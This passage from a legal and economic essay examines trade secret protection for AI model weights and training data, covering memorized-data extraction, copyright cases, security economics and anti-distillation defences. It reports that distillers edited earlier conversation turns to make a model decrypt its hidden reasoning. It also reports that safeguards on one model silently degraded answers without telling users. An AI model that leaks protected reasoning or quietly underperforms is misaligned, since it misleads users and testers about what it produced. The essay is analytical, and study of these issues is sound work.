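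| Barbero and colleagues | The weights | Notes or close imitations, useful for training |
| Morris and colleagues | Weights from before and after fine-tuning | Public substitutes for the notes |
| Huang and colleagues | Both sets of weights and some similar notes | The proportions of the mixture, such as the share from each medical specialty |

A developer has no trade secret claim over the public substitutes. If the substitutes work well enough, the developer's notes give it less of an advantage, but nobody has learned what the notes contain.

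### Why these rates don't transfer to private notes

A training set may contain many copies of a famous book, as well as reviews and quotations, but only one copy of a private note. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that memorization increases with the number of copies and with the size of the model. The rates for *Harry Potter* are therefore probably much too high for private notes, unless the notes are repeated elsewhere in the training data.

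But a developer can train on the same text repeatedly without meaning to. Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, so a patient with a long history may appear many times. Morris and colleagues also note that models can easily memorize a small fine-tuning dataset even if they can't memorize all of their original training data. At 3,000 characters each, the 200,000 notes would take up about 600 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. A company that trained on the notes several times in the final stage of training should expect far more memorization than one that mixed them once into trillions of words.

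The researchers also had the original texts, so they knew when they had succeeded. A stranger who gets a convincing note out of Model B cannot easily tell whether it describes a real patient or the model made it up. Getting the same unusual note repeatedly would be a good sign that it is real. Still, a defendant who argues that the notes were readily ascertainable should have to explain how outsiders would have recognized them as real.

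### Whether publishing the weights publishes the data

A defendant would argue that a developer who publishes weights also publishes everything that anyone can extract from them. *Arkeyo* supports this argument because a free program could turn the code published in that case back into source code.

The developer would answer that data nobody has extracted is neither generally known nor readily ascertainable. *Data General v. Grumman*, which protected machine-readable software, supports this argument. Memorized data seems at first to fit *Data General* better than *Arkeyo*, because nobody has a free program that recovers the training set from a weights file.

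To decide whether a training record held in a model's weights is still secret, a court would probably have to ask how much time, skill and money it takes to extract that record with the methods available at the relevant date. Information can be readily ascertainable before anybody has ascertained it, so the developer cannot rely merely on the fact that nobody has tried. But the mere possibility of extraction doesn't end secrecy either. Otherwise, a product that competitors could reverse engineer only with great effort could never contain a secret. Under this test, a note that the model outputs in response to a simple question is no longer secret, while one that it outputs only after the user types in half of it probably still is.

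Some notes could be secret on the day of release and lose their protection a year later, when somebody publishes a better extraction method. A developer can respond by adding filters to Model A, but it can't change the copies of Model B that people have already downloaded.

How outsiders got the weights matters too. People who study Model B got it from the company, so extracting its data looks like ordinary reverse engineering, although the licence may forbid it. For Model C, the company could argue that extracting notes from a stolen copy is improper means, as is downloading the leaked file. That argument would be weak once the weights were widely available.

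### Whether weights contain copies

Courts have come closest to these issues in copyright cases about whether a model contains copies of the works it trained on. GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model and outputting them in answers were both acts of reproduction (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

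ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to prompts as simple as a request for a song's refrain, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the parameters, in Taylor Wessing's (2025) translation, without requiring GEMA to locate them in any particular part of the model. It thought the details of how memorization works could stay open. OpenAI appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected memorization to be the main issue.

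The same court ruled the same way on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, which Rath (2026) covered in *Klage der Gema*. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which can reproduce a work without keeping every detail of it.

London's High Court had reached the opposite result on different evidence. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that Stability AI had imported infringing copies of its photographs into Britain by distributing the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The court found that the weights had never contained or stored copies, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. A model could not be an infringing copy just because its training had involved copies. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and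 according to Tobitt (2025) it argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. Getty could win on that point even if the weights contain no copies. In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Pinsent Masons expected the Court of Appeal to hear the case in November 2026.

When Lemley and Cooper (2026) wrote *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, American courts had not yet ruled on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. They expect judges to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law, though they find it unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he used to represent AI companies in such cases. Their test resembles the trade secret question of whether information is readily ascertainable, so evidence about how easily text can be extracted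 from a model could be useful in both copyright and trade secret cases.

Copyright and trade secret law still protect different things. Weights can contain a copy of a text that remains secret. Even if every appeal court agreed with Munich that weights contain copies, a court deciding a trade secret claim would still have to determine whether competitors could read them. A finding like the one in *Getty*, that the weights contained no copies, would not help a developer whose model outputs a private note to anyone who prompts it.

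The same evidence can help a copyright claim but hurt a trade secret claim. GEMA strengthened its case by showing that simple questions produced the lyrics. If a company uses simple questions to prove that a chatbot contains its secret formula, it also gives the defendant evidence that anyone could have obtained the formula. It would be safer to prompt the model with a long passage that only the company has. If the model completes the document, the company can show that its secret was used in training without showing that outsiders could extract it.

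### Secrets that other people put into a model

In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the ChatGPT case mentioned earlier, Rebecca Trinidad alleged that several of her frameworks, including one for getting AI agents to work together, were trade secrets that OpenAI had turned into products. The federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim for good in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*. The court relied on *Monsanto* and noted that she had not alleged any measures to keep the frameworks secret.

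Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms of use gave her ownership of ChatGPT's outputs, but the judge answered that she had to show secrecy as well as ownership. Trinidad also called the terms a coercive contract that she had no real chance to negotiate. The judge thought this did not matter, because the issue was whether she had protected her information, and she had accepted its disclosure whether or not the contract was enforceable.

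The ruling goes further than any extraction study would suggest, because it did not require proof that OpenAI had trained on the conversations or that another user could retrieve them. An owner who discloses a secret on such terms may lose trade secret protection immediately, even if the provider never uses the information.

*Trinidad* gives less guidance on cases where an employee pastes a company secret into a personal account without permission. Since the company did not consent, a court would probably look at the company's precautions, such as a written policy, training and controls on which tools employees can use. IPWatchdog recommends all of these and considers a blanket ban on AI tools unrealistic. According to IPWatchdog, a business contract in which the provider promises not to train on customers' data or disclose it works much like a nondisclosure agreement. It is undecided whether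 such a contract is enough on its own, and an opponent could point out that providers may keep some data to detect abuse.

A promise not to train on a company's data protects the company much better than an assurance that training is harmless. Tishler (2026), in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, warns that companies may have relied on statements that models don't store their training data, which the results of Liu and colleagues contradict. She also asks what happens when a company fine-tunes a commercial model on its own documents and the model then reproduces someone else's confidential ones. She sees no reason why the mechanism would not extend to business information. That is possible, but a model is much less likely to reproduce a document that appeared once in its training data than a bestseller.

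A company that unexpectedly received a rival's document in a model's output would not be liable for receiving it. The company would be at risk if it used the document after it had reason to know what the document was, for example because the text carried the rival's name and a confidentiality notice. Deleting the output and keeping a record of the incident would be sensible.

The developer of the model is usually in a similar position. A developer that crawls billions of web pages has little reason to know that one of them contains a stolen formula until the owner sends a letter saying so. The federal statute also covers secrets that people acquire by accident or mistake, but only if they learned of the mistake before materially changing their position. A developer that had already spent millions training on the data could argue that the letter came too late. The owner would reply that the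 developer can still filter the formula out of the model's answers, and that continuing to supply it after the letter is a new disclosure.

None of this restores a secret that was already public. If the formula was on an open website long enough for a crawler to find it, competitors may have found it too. The owner should first work out how widely the formula had spread before the training, because the model may have made little difference.

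### One note or the whole collection

A collection can be a trade secret separately from the records in it, as *Compulife* illustrates. By the same reasoning, extracting one clinical note doesn't end the secrecy of the other 199,999, or of the collection as a whole. The result is the same under the EU definition.

A small extraction could do wider damage in two ways. First, the company's annotators presumably labelled the notes using a common scheme, which a competitor might be able to work out from a few dozen examples. If the scheme was valuable and secret, the company would lose it along with those examples. Second, the extractor might publish the prompts that worked. Other people could then extract every note those prompts elicit, so a single post could make many notes readily ascertainable, though not those the model hadn't memorized.

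The individual notes may have little trade secret value, because a competitor would probably gain little from the record of one patient's visit. Exposure could seriously harm the patient, but that is a matter for health privacy law. The company's main asset is its large, consistent and annotated collection, which a rival would need years to assemble.

### If 0.5% of the notes can come out of Model B

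Suppose someone with modest skill can extract 1,000 of the 200,000 notes (0.5%) from Model B, and that each of these appears on average once in 1,000 attempts after a suitable opening. A 95% chance of seeing any one of them would take about 3,000 attempts, or 3 million attempts for all 1,000. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 1.5 billion tokens. If running the model costs $0.50 per million tokens, the total is about $750.

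At that price, a court would probably consider the 1,000 notes readily ascertainable if an outsider could find the openings. Many clinical notes begin with stock phrases, so some openings would not be hard to guess. The notes would be much safer if the model reproduced each one only when given a long and specific opening, because the people who know that opening already have the note.

| Condition of a note | The note itself | The collection |
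|---|---|---|
| Encoded, but no known method produces it | Secret, if the company guards the original | Secret |
| Extractable only with text that outsiders lack, or with long specialist work | Probably secret, though a person who extracts it lawfully may use it | Secret |
| Extractable cheaply with a published method | Probably not secret, even if nobody has tried | Still secret, but the claim now rests on the other notes |
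| Extracted and posted | Not secret once competitors can readily find it | Still secret, unless the posted notes give away the annotation scheme |

The other 199,000 notes, or 99.5%, remain secret, and so does the collection as a whole. A thief who copied the complete set from the company's servers would still be liable. The company should leave the exposed notes out of its list of trade secrets, because a defendant would otherwise use them to attack the whole claim.

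In practice the company would have to estimate the percentage. If it tested 2,000 randomly chosen notes and extracted 10, its best estimate would be 0.5%, but the true number of extractable notes among all 200,000 could reasonably be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800. Even if it extracted none of the 2,000, up to about 300 of the 200,000 might still be extractable. A test also covers only the methods the company tried. Since the spring of 2026, a test that omits fine-tuning has been hard to justify.

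The notes should be harder to extract from Model A, because the company can limit queries, filter the answers and refuse to let customers fine-tune. After Model C leaked, the notes in it were as exposed as those in Model B, but the company had required the 40 research groups to keep the file secret, so it can say that it never chose to give the public access to the notes.

### Whether filtering, deduplication or differential privacy is enough

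No court appears to have decided which of these measures an owner must take. *Rockwell* suggests weighing the cost of a precaution against the protection it would have added, and the three measures differ greatly in both cost and protection.

The company can filter the notes before training or the model's answers afterward. Removing names, dates and unusual details from the notes protects patients and makes each note less revealing, but also removes some of what the model could learn. Filtering answers works for Model A, where every answer passes through the company's servers. It can't be relied on for Model B, because users run it on their own computers and can leave the filter out.

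Deduplication means removing repeated text before training. It is inexpensive and addresses one of the best-established causes of memorization, so a court could easily fault a developer that skipped it. For clinical notes, it has to catch paragraphs that doctors copied from visit to visit as well as identical files. It reduces the risk of memorization but doesn't eliminate it, since a model can memorize an unusual passage after seeing it only a few times.

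Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. In the basic definition, including a record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. The factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 3,000 when ε = 8. Even a factor of 3,000 can leave the risk small. If a model that had never seen a note would produce a certain passage from it once in a trillion attempts, a model trained on the note would do so at most about three times in a billion.

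Unlike the protection from safety training and output filters, this guarantee survives anything outsiders later do with the weights, including fine-tuning, as long as they don't have the notes themselves. But it weakens quickly if information repeats. With ε = 1 and the same paragraph in ten notes, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, so a developer needs to remove duplicates before training. The guarantee also doesn't hide patterns common to many notes, such as the share from each specialty or the annotation scheme.

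Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy and requires more computing power, and a court that accepts Posner's view of security would probably not require every developer to use it. A developer that used deduplication, removed identifying details and tested for extraction before releasing Model B would have a respectable argument that it took reasonable care of the notes, even though a few still leaked. Its opponent's best answer would be that the developer could have trained Model B without the notes and used them only for Model A. The developer would need evidence, preferably from before the release, that the notes improved Model B enough to justify the risk.

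## Working out how much security the law rewards

Trade secret law gives a developer a good reason to take basic care of its weights, but once its precautions would satisfy a court, extra security adds little legal protection. The developer will then pay for more security only if the thefts prevented would cost it more than the security. That calculation leaves out any harm a stolen model does to other people. California and the EU have begun to regulate the security of weights directly because they regard the theft of a powerful model as a danger to the public.

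### Why the law could raise or lower spending

An owner that takes too little care loses its trade secret claim altogether, which should make careless owners spend more on security. Legal remedies should have the opposite effect, because an owner can spend less if it expects a court to stop a thief and award damages.

Lichtman, a law professor, describes trade secret law as explicitly making self-help (people's own efforts to protect themselves) a condition of legal protection. Lichtman challenges the usual assumption that the government has less reason to help owners who can protect themselves cheaply.

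Economists have mostly emphasized the defensive spending that trade secret law saves. Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, explained the law partly by this saving. Without the law, DuPont would have had to roof its half-built plant or accept the loss of its secret. Posner's *Rockwell* opinion, written the same year, warned against requiring perfect security.

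Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argues that without legal protection companies would spend too much on secrecy. But he doubts that comparing the costs of guarding and spying, as the *DuPont* court did, can settle every case. Analysing a rival's chemical and walking through a rival's shop to learn its prices are both legal, though they are cheap to do and expensive to prevent.

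Much of what customers do with an AI model falls into the same category. If Lemley is right, developers should rely partly on the law for protection against thieves, but almost entirely on their own defences against customers.

Robert Bone, a law professor, argued in 1998 that trade secret law has no convincing justification as a separate body of law, and that contract law should handle most of the disputes it covers. He was still sceptical about fifteen years later, in *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law*. He has also criticized the precautions requirement. An owner of something valuable already has a reason to guard it, so the requirement mainly changes the behaviour of owners that would otherwise have judged a precaution not worth taking. Posner justified the requirement in *Rockwell* by saying that precautions help a court tell theft from honest discovery. That is a good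 reason to admit them as evidence, but a weaker reason to deny all protection to an owner that can prove theft in some other way.

Stronger legal protection might even increase security spending. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy* warns that an overly robust law could encourage costly and socially inefficient security measures, presumably because companies would keep more things secret. Chambers also raises the possibility that, as AI tools make information easier to extract, owners might have to keep improving their defences just to keep their legal rights, using money that could have gone into research.

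### What little evidence there is

Levine and Sichelman (2018), in *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?*, described empirical studies of trade secrecy as "scant" and those of startups as nonexistent. They used a survey of American startups in software, biotechnology, medical devices and hardware to learn how widely these companies rely on secrecy and how important it is to them compared with patents, copyright and being first to market. Such a survey shows who keeps secrets, but not how much less they would spend on guarding them if courts offered more help, or how much more if courts demanded better precautions.

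The most direct evidence is an anecdote about one company. Michael Risch, a law professor, had a client that installed expensive protections in China but only standard ones in the United States. Written Description (2018) quotes Risch as saying that the only difference was that the client thought it could not enforce trade secret rights in China. The blog calls the example "hardly empirically bulletproof", but it is what Friedman, Landes, Posner and Lemley would predict.

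In *Trade Secret Law and Information Development Incentives*, Risch argues that the law adds little incentive to innovate, possibly because companies would create secret information anyway and could protect it themselves. The law could still reduce spending on secrecy, since without it a company may invent just as much but spend more on hiding the results.

Uncertainty probably raises security spending too. Meade, in *Indecision*, complains that courts apply the precautions requirement inconsistently, even within a single jurisdiction. An owner that cannot predict how much security a judge will require may buy more than any judge would have required.

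### An invented calculation for Model A

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a theft of Model A's weights would cost the example developer $500 million, and the chance of one is 10% a year. A security upgrade costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 5%. The developer's expected loss would fall from $50 million to $25 million a year, so the upgrade is worth buying because it saves $5 million a year more than it costs.

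Now suppose courts would return 60% of the loss. Each theft would cost the developer only $200 million, and the upgrade would save $10 million a year, half of what it costs, so the developer would be better off without it. If the developer expects to recover 20% of its losses, the upgrade saves $20 million a year and breaks even.

A developer would be rash to count on recovering 60% of its losses. Some leakers are anonymous, others cannot pay, and a rival may owe damages only for a short head start. If the developer could sue only one thief in four, and recovered 60% of its losses from each, it would recover 15% on average. The upgrade would then save $21.25 million and just pay for itself.

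The law may also deter some thieves. If the risk of prison reduced the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 6%, and the upgrade halved the remaining chance, the upgrade would save only $15 million, even if courts returned nothing. Deterrence can thus also replace security, and society gains if the threat of prosecution costs less than the upgrade.

| Assumption | Expected yearly loss without the upgrade | Expected yearly loss with it | Saving | Worth $20 million? |
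|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts return nothing | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Courts return 60% | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Courts return 60%, but only if the developer has bought the upgrade | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Courts return 60%, but half of thieves are beyond their reach | $35 million | $17.5 million | $17.5 million | No |
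| Courts return nothing, and each theft also costs outsiders $1 billion | $150 million, including outsiders' losses | $75 million | $75 million | Yes |

The third row shows the effect of forfeiture. If a court would find the developer's present precautions inadequate, the upgrade both halves the chance of theft and makes the losses recoverable. It is then worth four times as much to the developer as it would be if the precautions were already adequate. This applies only to a developer near the minimum standard. Model A's staff agreements, access limits and logs would probably satisfy a court already, so the second row fits it better. The rule therefore gives careless owners a strong reason to improve their security, but gives the large laboratories with the most valuable weights very little.

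### Foreign states and harm to outsiders

A foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to obey an American injunction or pay damages. The developer would therefore recover nothing in court and, on the figures above, would have the full $25 million incentive to buy the upgrade if it worked against such an agency. It might not work, because measures that stop a dishonest employee may do little against a well-funded team with months to prepare.

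The developer's own loss could also be much smaller if a state used the weights for intelligence or military work and never sold a competing product. If that kind of theft cost the developer only $50 million in repairs and damage to its reputation, the upgrade would save it $2.5 million a year. After *duPont v. Christopher*, a court also usually wouldn't treat the theft as proof that the developer's precautions were inadequate. Trade secret law thus offers no compensation for state theft and seldom requires precautions against it.

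The largest harm from the theft of a model may fall on outsiders. Criminals might use the stolen model for cyberattacks, for instance, without the limits and monitoring that the developer applies to its own customers. The developer would bear little of that harm, and trade secret damages would not go to the victims.

Suppose that a second upgrade would cost $40 million a year and cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The developer would refuse it, because it would save the company at most $20 million. Counting the $1 billion loss to outsiders, the upgrade would save $60 million. That total is somewhat too high, because part of the developer's loss would be a gain to whoever got a cheaper model. But even if the developer's loss counted for nothing, the upgrade would still cover its cost by saving outsiders $40 million.

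### Courts' standards and RAND's security levels

In May 2024 the research organization RAND published a report that defined five security levels for model weights, based on the kind of attacker each should stop. The levels predate much of the present industry, but they show how much less the courts require than security specialists had in mind. The last column gives a rough estimate of how a court would treat a developer that had not reached each level.

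| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Would trade secret law probably require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | Yes, for a file this valuable |
| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest insiders | In part, mainly through agreements, access limits and records |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Probably not |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | No |

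RAND recommended reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them, setting up programmes to detect insider threats, and hiring outside experts to attack the system. It also recommended confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data on its way to and from a chip and prevents other software, including the cloud host's, from accessing it. RAND expected the highest level of security to require years of work and help from governments.

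*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most inference (running a trained model to answer requests) is done without confidential computing, which it estimates adds roughly 10–20% delay. Confidential computing also leaves the weights unencrypted in the graphics chip's memory, where someone with physical access might read them. The paper cites a demonstration in which an observer rebuilt a neural network exactly by recording only the traffic between a server and its graphics chip.

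A judge who followed Posner would consider what this protection costs. If 10% more delay meant buying 10% more hardware, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would pay another $100 million a year. In the example above, thefts of Model A would cost the developer an average of $50 million a year, so the protection would cost more than it saved even if it stopped every theft. It might be worth buying for a company with fewer customers and equally valuable weights.

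A developer will find it harder to justify skipping a protection that barely slows its model. Jain and colleagues wrote software that scatters the weights around a chip's memory, so that someone who copies the raw contents cannot easily reassemble them. In their tests, the model ran nearly as fast as before. The software does not help if an attacker has taken over the host's operating system, and their stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". Still, as such tools become common, a developer that rents its computers will find it harder to explain why it did not use one.

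Some developers have promised more security than a court would require. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter internal standard, ASL-3, which includes measures to protect the weights from thieves who do not work for a state. That corresponds roughly to RAND's third level. The company had not determined that the model needed the standard, and it expected its first attempt to be imperfect. Developers can change such commitments, so anyone relying on one should check the current version. If a developer's precautions fell short of its commitment, the defendant in a trade secret case would quote the commitment as evidence, even if the precautions would otherwise have been good enough.

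### Duties that do not depend on secrecy

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and companies may redact trade secrets from the framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

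That penalty is too small to justify a $20 million upgrade. The publicity may matter more, because regulators, customers and opponents in court can compare the company's conduct with its framework. Under the provision on weights, a company must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so it could lose its best model to a competitor without having to tell the state.

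The EU's AI Act is stricter. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signatories say which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside thieves who do not work for a state, and protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Trade secret law has no such exception, so it can protect the weights of a mediocre model too.

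Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, more than half the loss from the theft of Model A. A fine that large could change the developer's calculation if the company thinks the Commission would impose it. "Adequate" is as open to argument as "reasonable" is in trade secret law. But the EU duty exists to protect the public, so a company would find it harder to argue that a precaution was not worth its cost to the business.

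### Reasons to hide a breach

A developer that discovers a theft may want to keep quiet, because rivals who learn that a copy exists may look for it. Customers, investors and regulators will also ask how the thief got in, and the answers may help a defendant argue that the developer was careless.

Complete silence would damage the developer's claim, because innocent recipients have to be warned before they become liable. The developer will probably send private letters to the people who have the file and tell no one else. This protects its secret, but people the stolen model might harm do not learn of the theft. It is hard to know how often this happens, because breaches that companies successfully hide do not appear in statistics.

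Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of the conflict. Signatories of the EU code report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the authorities rather than the public within five days. Careful investigation can still be uncomfortable for a company, because a written account of how a thief got in is also evidence about the company's precautions. Companies usually have lawyers direct these investigations so they can claim legal privilege over the findings.

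### Weights awaiting release

A developer has little commercial reason to guard weights it plans to publish. If the example developer intends to release Model B in two months, a theft now would lose it at most a two-month lead. Suppose that lead is worth $10 million. Over those two months, the upgrade that cut the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points would reduce its expected loss by less than $100,000 and cost about $3.3 million.

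Outsiders may still care a great deal about the theft, because the developer might not release the model. If the last round of safety tests showed that the model could help someone design a weapon, the company could cancel the release, but a thief who took the weights a week earlier would still have them. SB 53 and the EU code both cover unreleased weights, and neither makes an exception for models the developer expects to release soon.

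### Heavier defences against distillation

Developers have recently invested a lot in stopping distillation, where they can expect little help from trade secret law. This may be because companies spend more on protecting themselves when they cannot rely on courts, but other explanations are just as good. Distillation threatens developers' sales, and they also describe it as a safety problem because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

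Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. Most of the effort went into protecting the model's reasoning. According to Xu (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a model that Anthropic trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Hiding the full reasoning therefore reduces the benefit of distillation, but a rival with only the summaries still gets a capable model.

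Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the main technical change. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with the next message so that the model can continue its work. Distillers found they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before each block have not changed since it was produced. If they have, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

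The rule applies to every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 for four slightly older models. On several models, a block also works only for the account that created it or one linked to it, so a distiller cannot simply move its collection to a new account after a ban. Some honest customers also edit old messages, for ordinary reasons such as shortening a long conversation or adding a tool, and they must now change their software. If they have the reasoning removed instead, the model may generate many more tokens to make up for it.

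Anthropic also uses a classifier, a program that labels requests, to detect attempts at extracting reasoning. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. At that rate, a company that handled 100 million requests a day could block up to 100,000 honest ones. Xu reports that since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1%, so some honest customers will pay for answers they never receive.

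OpenAI described similar measures in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. He objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. Strange reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so a customer who can't see it may not stop the agent until it has done damage.

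Trade secret law probably did not cause these changes, but it favours them, because hidden reasoning is easier to claim as a secret than ordinary answers. Chambers similarly argues that stronger defences around a system prompt both keep outsiders from learning it and strengthen the developer's trade secret claim.

Outside researchers can lose access as well. C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security* lists tighter verification for educational and research accounts among Anthropic's earlier responses. These checks are understandable because a fraudulent account can pretend to belong to a university, but they also delay legitimate researchers.

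A worse problem arose in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that could weaken its answers without telling the user. Accounts differ about which requests they affected. WinBuzzer (2026) describes hidden measures against distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, says that suspected distillers were already visibly switched to another model, and that the hidden limits applied to work on developing advanced language models. The post's author expected the hidden limits to catch some safety research too, because the boundary between the two is blurred.

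In either case, researchers could no longer be sure they were testing the model's real abilities. A tester who asked whether Fable 5 could do something dangerous might have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Anthropic apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and made the safeguards visible, although WinBuzzer points out that distillers may find visible safeguards easier to probe.

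PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* says that only restricting who may use a model would stop distillation completely. It suggests that laboratories may end up spending as much on access controls and identity checks as on training. That looks pessimistic given Anthropic's figures. If they hold up, a developer can prevent most collection of its model's outputs for distillation and still sell to the public.

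Other developers are less certain to do the same. Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic said publicly that it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. A developer that does nothing keeps the money and also attracts the distillers that other companies have turned away, so each company's defences are less effective unless its competitors adopt them too. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested that these corporate defences could reduce the need for immediate government action. Lichtman questioned this usual assumption about self-help, which is least convincing when companies that spend nothing on defence profit from the distillers' business.
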